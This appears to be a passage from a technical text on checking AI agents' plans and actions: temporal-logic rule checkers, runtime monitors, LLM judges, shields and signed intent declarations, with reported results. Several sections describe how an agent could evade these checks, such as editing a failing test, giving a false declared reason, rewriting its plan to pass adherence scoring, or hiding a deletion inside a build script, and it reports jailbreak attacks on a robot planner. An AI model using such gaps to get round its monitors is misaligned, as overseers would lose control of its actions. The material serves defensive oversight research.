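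Most of a model's representations, including those behind much of its automatic behavior, lie outside the J-space. A trained habit could well lie there too. The Sokoban network favored short routes without representing their length, and a language model might also have learned to edit tests that are hard to pass without having any internal word for cheating. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to put into words the hidden trigger of a *backdoor*, which makes it misbehave, even when other tools can detect the trigger in the activations. They are not sure that an autoencoder would find the trigger.

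## Checking plans before and during execution

An overseer who can't find an agent's motives in its activations can still check its plan and block its actions. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up disk space by deleting last year's invoices. The company also has a rule, "never delete before a backup is confirmed". At least three things can go wrong:

- The plan breaks the rule by deleting the invoices before confirming the backup.
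- The plan obeys the rule but deletes this year's invoices, which the user needs.
- The plan is right, but the agent deletes a different folder.

A *rule check* compares the plan with the rules, a *goal check* compares it with what the user wanted, and an *adherence check* compares the agent's actions with the plan. An agent can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

### Rules about order

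The backup rule concerns the order of steps, so nobody can check it by looking at the deletion alone. *Temporal logic* is a notation for statements about sequences. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, use a version with these operators:

```
G p      p holds at every step
F p      p holds at some step, now or later
X p      p holds at the next step
p U q    q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it
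```

Because a plan can branch, each operator also has a letter in front of it, A for "on every path" or E for "on at least one path". The backup rule becomes AG(delete → confirmed), where "confirmed" is true once a step that confirms the backup has finished. Here is the rule applied to two plans with the same four steps:

| Step | First plan | Already confirmed? | Rule | Reordered plan | Already confirmed? | Rule |
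|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | list the old invoices | no | holds | list the old invoices | no | holds |
| 2 | copy them to the backup | no | holds | copy them to the backup | no | holds |
| 3 | delete them | no | **broken** | confirm the backup | no | holds |
| 4 | confirm the backup | no | holds | delete them | yes | holds |

The first plan fails at step 3, and the reordered plan passes. A slightly different formula, A[¬delete U confirmed], also forbids deleting before confirming a backup, but it requires the agent to confirm one at some point, so a harmless plan that only lists files would fail.

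The reordered plan would still delete the invoices if step 3 reported that the backup had failed. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that also cover what a step returned and which item it concerned. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after a check on that reservation shows that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. A similar backup rule would allow the deletion only after a step had reported a successful backup of the same invoices. A plan could satisfy this rule by branching after step 3 and stopping if the backup had failed.

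### Checking the whole plan in advance

In CaMeLoT, the agent writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Other software converts the program into a diagram of states and transitions, and a model checker examines every path through it, much as model checkers do for a BDI agent's program. If a path breaks a rule, the agent receives a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. The diagram allows a loop to repeat any number of times, so the checker can reject a plan that would be safe in practice.

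Checking a plan before execution is particularly useful for rules about what must happen later. For example, one of Nikolaou and colleagues' rules requires an agent that opens a security incident ticket to resolve or escalate it eventually. A monitor that checks one action at a time can't enforce this rule, because when the agent fails to act there is no action to block. In a test with seven rules and one unsafe plan for each, CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, while a simplified version of an earlier system that checks each call separately caught one. This gap is unsurprising because the researchers had chosen rules that such a system can't easily express.

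Other rules depend on facts that aren't available until the plan runs. When Nikolaou and colleagues tried to reproduce 28 of the earlier system's rules, they could check 22 fully in advance. The rest depended on facts such as who has access to a shared file when the agent uses it. Plan length is another obstacle. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, an August 2026 survey, found no study that had model-checked plans on the scale of realistic software repairs, which can involve hundreds of actions.

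The alternative is to check each action just before it happens. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that does this while the model is generating a tool call. If a run has followed the rules so far, any call that Agent-C allows will keep it compliant, though this guarantee covers only rules that somebody has written down. According to the survey, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance rate from 83.7% to 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 77.4% to 100%.

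### Who writes the rules

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans against rules that a designer supplies, such as not harming people. A language model uses the robot's current map of its surroundings to turn these rules into temporal-logic formulas about particular places and objects. The model never receives the user's prompt, so a malicious user can't use it to make the model drop a rule. Ordinary software then tests the plan against the formulas and replaces the plan if it violates them.

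The researchers tested RoboGuard on a robot planner based on GPT-4o. They ran 210 trials for each method of attack, using seven harmful tasks, such as blocking an emergency exit, each worded in ten ways and tried in three kinds of simulated environments. The most effective attack prepared in advance led the planner to produce unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in 5.2% of trials. RoboGuard didn't stop the robot from completing any of ten harmless tasks.

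Ravichandran and colleagues prove that any plan RoboGuard lets through satisfies its formulas, so the remaining failures came from missing or unsuitable formulas. To write suitable formulas in some trials, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When it wrote formulas without reasoning first, the attackers' success rate in one set of trials rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), people write each rule in a simpler form, as a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour something, the software checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, and stops the robot if it isn't.

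Researchers wrote rules for 25 kinds of risk and tested them on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions. The category results add up to 422 cases in which the agent tried to run a program, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). Another 58 cases were in two categories where the agent's code did not contain the intended fault, and excluding them raises the rate to 91%. The researchers also judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. Because they wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, the results are little evidence of how the rules would handle unforeseen risks.

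With handwritten rules, a simulated household robot completed none of the hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less reliable, with 95.6% precision but 71.0% recall, so they missed nearly three in ten hazards. (Elsewhere the paper says these rules stopped 95.6% of hazards, which is incompatible with that recall.) One rule did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe, while another banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

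### A verified plan still needs a monitor

Soteria checks the plan in advance and then checks each action. In tests on 207 tasks with four models, agents using Soteria broke no rules. With AgentSpec, which He and colleagues used for comparison, the agents followed the rules in 46.5–93% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task.

Soteria's perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor blocked any call that would break the rules used for scoring. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. Their experiment with parts of the system removed is more informative. These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini on 50 airline tasks:

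| Set-up | Tasks without a violation | Total violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 13 |
| Verified plan | 80% | 10 |
| Verified plan built from ready-made parts | 80% | 12 |
| The same, with a monitor during execution | 100% | 0 |

Verification alone prevented few violations. In a related test with the same model and ready-made parts, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, so most of the violations in the third row probably came from agents that departed from a verified plan. Soteria shows the agent the plan as a list of remaining steps but normally lets the agent choose its actions. It has a stricter mode that permits only the planned actions, like the executors that enforced plan order for software agents.

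When the monitor blocked an action, the agent could look up what to do instead in the plan. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of retail tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative. On a set of long tasks involving files and documents, however, the four models completed only 9.3–18.6%, so obeying the rules doesn't ensure that an agent finishes its task.

### Judging the goal and the actions

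Nikolaou and colleagues found the same gap. In 22 of 97 test tasks, both CaMeLoT and the earlier system approved plans that didn't accomplish what the user asked for. CaMeLoT can turn parts of a request into additional rules, such as "the agent must eventually check the transaction history". A language model chooses from ten templates and fills in the names of tools, and ordinary code then writes the rule as a formula. Such a rule could catch a plan that never deletes anything, but if it requires only a call to the deletion tool, it wouldn't catch a plan that deletes the wrong year's invoices.

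A more flexible approach is to have language models judge the whole run. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, propose the Goal-Plan-Action framework, which divides this work among several judges. Each judge reads the *trace*, the record of the agent's instructions, messages and tool calls, after software has removed repeated messages. Its prompt also defines what to score, describes the agent system and includes one or two examples. The judge has no correct answer to compare with. It gives a score from 0 to 3, and three of the scores bear directly on the goal and the plan:

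- *Plan quality*: does the plan break the goal into the right steps, without unnecessary ones, and choose suitable tools?
- *Plan adherence*: do the actions correspond to each step of the plan?
- *Goal fulfilment*: does the result satisfy the user's request?

Four other scores cover the choice of tools, the correctness of tool calls, logical consistency and efficiency.

If the agent changes its plan, the plan-quality judge also considers whether the new plan addresses the reason for the change, and the adherence judge compares the agent's actions with the new steps. An agent that finds its mug broken and rewrites its plan to use another can therefore get full marks. But an agent could also get full marks for adherence by rewriting its plan whenever it wanted to do something else, and only the plan-quality score would be likely to reveal this.

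Jia and colleagues tested the judges on traces from an AI research assistant that searches the web. Experts had already marked 281 errors in the 59 test traces. Together, the judges found 267 of them (95%), while a single judge looking for every kind of error found at most 154 (55%). The two plan judges were less reliable than the total suggests:

| | Plan adherence | Plan quality |
|---|---|---|
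| Errors of this kind | 65 | 14 |
| Share that the judge found | 89% | 71% |
| Share of the judge's alarms that matched a marked error | 52% | 37% |
| Agreement with human scores | 86% | 70% |

The last row treats the two middle scores as one. Jia and colleagues found that the experts had missed some real errors, so the judges probably raised fewer false alarms than the third row implies. Cohen's kappa between the adherence judge and human scores was 0.77, much higher than the 0.31–0.34 that Oota and colleagues reported for their strict verifier. The tasks and scales differed, but a judge that doesn't have to penalize harmless deviations from a plan should agree with people more often.

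The evidence is weakest for the goal check. There were only 14 errors of plan quality, and the comparisons with human scores don't cover goal fulfilment. A judge also has to get the user's goal from the trace alone. If the user of the invented coding agent asked it to make a failing test pass, a plan to change the expected total would satisfy the request as worded. A good judge would infer that the user wanted a working invoice function, but this wouldn't be stated in the request.

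### Shields

None of these plan checks helps if a fast policy has no plan to read. A *shield* is software that sits between a policy and the world. It uses a model of the environment to predict what each proposed action could lead to, and blocks the action if a violation might then become unavoidable. The shield works from a set W of safe states in which at least one action is certain, according to the model, to keep the agent in W:

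```
allow action a in state s  only if  every next state that
                                    the model considers possible is in W
```

Suppose a delivery robot that must not enter a road is moving at 2 metres per second, and the shield's model assumes that it can decelerate by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice that deceleration, or 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre. If the robot is 3 metres from the road, the shield can let it continue for one more second, which leaves 1 metre. The shield must then make it brake, even though driving on for another moment would not yet break the rule.

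The shield does this regardless of the policy's goal. It treats a policy that has misjudged the distance the same as one that has learned to take a short cut across the road. It therefore needs no information about the robot's intentions, and blocking an action doesn't provide any.

Now suppose the path is covered in wet leaves and the robot can slow down by only 0.5 metres per second every second. It needs 4 metres to stop, so it slides 3 metres into the road. The shield's calculation was correct for the model, but its guarantee holds only if the model includes everything that can happen. Engineers could assume the worst braking they consider possible. The shield would then make the robot start braking 4 metres from the road even on a dry day, when 1 metre would be enough, and the guarantee would still fail on ice.

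RoboGuard also relies on a model, its map. In one demonstration, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot detected someone, RoboGuard generated a rule against driving into that person and blocked the plan. If the robot's sensors had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no basis for that rule. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would lead to safety failures.

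For software agents, the model is often a set of *tool contracts*, descriptions of what each tool requires and is guaranteed to return. Soteria compares every tool's result with its contract and halts the run if they don't match. This can reveal that the model was wrong, but only after the tool has acted and only if the error is visible in the result.

### Recording a reason with every action

Checks and shields can stop an action without establishing why the agent wanted to take it. One remedy is to require the agent to give a reason with each tool call and to refuse any call without one. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes a detailed version of this. Sato submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The version of 10 June 2026 is not a standard.

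Under the proposal, an agent sends a declaration with every action it requests. For the invented coding agent, the main parts might look like this:

```
requested_action:   edit the invoice test
declared_goal:      correct an outdated expected total
reasoning_basis:    INFERENCE: "the old total looks like a typing error"
confidence_level:   0.9
hem_urgency:        NONE      (no need to ask a person first)
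```

A separate enforcement component rejects any request without a declaration. It writes the declaration to a tamper-evident log before the action, so the agent can't invent a reason afterwards. If the agent retries a refused request, the agent must explain what has changed. After each action, the component compares what the agent did with what it declared and refers any mismatch to a person.

A digital signature shows that whoever holds a secret key signed a text and that nobody has altered it since. Combined with the log, it can establish that this agent's session produced this declaration before the edit, though that depends on who can use the key. At the lowest of the draft's three security levels, the application manages the key, while at the middle level the agent's code can't reach it.

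But a signature can't show that the declaration is true. An agent that thinks the old total is a typing error could send the declaration above, and so could one that just wants the test to pass. Both would get a valid signature, and both edits would match the requested action. Sato explicitly treats the confidence level as the agent's own claim, which the enforcement component doesn't verify. The stated reason is also an unverified claim, much like a chain of thought. An inspector could test the stated reason by giving the agent another invoice with clear evidence that the old total is right, and seeing whether it edits the test anyway.

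False declarations can still be useful, because they commit the agent to an account that investigators can compare with other evidence. For that, they need records of the whole system as well as the agent's stated reasons. For the edited test, they would want:

- the exact input to the model call that produced the edit
- the version of the plan that was current at the time
- anything the agent had retrieved from its memory
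- every tool call and its result, in order

Many agents don't record all of this. Two of the three agent systems that Jia and colleagues studied left no explicit plan in their traces, so the plan judges had nothing to score. Records of final answers are a poor substitute, because an agent can reach the same answer by different steps. *AgentLTL* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the order of tool calls, gives an example in which an agent answered the same question about some code correctly in two runs but took different steps each time.

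The draft's log would supply some of these records, since each declaration can refer to earlier events and the component logs the outcome of each action. Sato argues that such a log would help companies comply with Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems. Complying with that requirement would not ensure that the reasons in the log are true.

### "Run the build script"

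Every check described so far depends on how much detail the plan contains. Suppose the coding agent plans to repair the invoice function, run the tests, run the build script and report back. A build script is a file of commands that turns source code into a finished program. In this project, somebody has added a command to the script that deletes old backups to save space. The plan passes everything:

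| Check | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Rule check | The plan has no "delete" step, so the backup rule is satisfied |
| Goal check | Building the program after a repair is sensible |
| Adherence check | The agent ran the script at the planned point |
| Signed declaration | The agent declared that it would run the script, and it did |

The script deleted the backups, but the agent may have written its plan honestly without having read the script. An agent that wanted to delete the backups could also put the command in the script first and then write the same plan.

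Existing tools have this blind spot to varying degrees. AgentSpec's rules for coding agents examine the text of the program the agent is about to run. A rule might look for the deletion command "rm", which doesn't appear in a line that only starts another script. Wang, Poskitt and Sun note that tracing how data moves through the program would make detection more accurate. Soteria verifies its ready-made sub-plans separately and considers only their contracts when it checks a larger plan. It also assumes that the contracts for individual tools are right. If the build tool's contract guarantees a finished program but doesn't mention backups, verification will find nothing wrong.

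An overseer could require the agent to open the script and list its commands in the plan. But those commands may start other programs, and a plan that described them all would be too long for a person to read and perhaps for a model checker to handle. Dividing the delivery robot's grasp(parcel7) into smaller steps had the same problem, because a network still controlled each step.

Restricting what the script can affect is often more practical. The operating system can run it in a sandbox that lets it write only to the build folder, so the deletion would fail whether or not the plan mentioned it. This protects the backups without anyone having to understand the script. However, a script that stayed inside the build folder could still produce a program that charged customers the wrong total.
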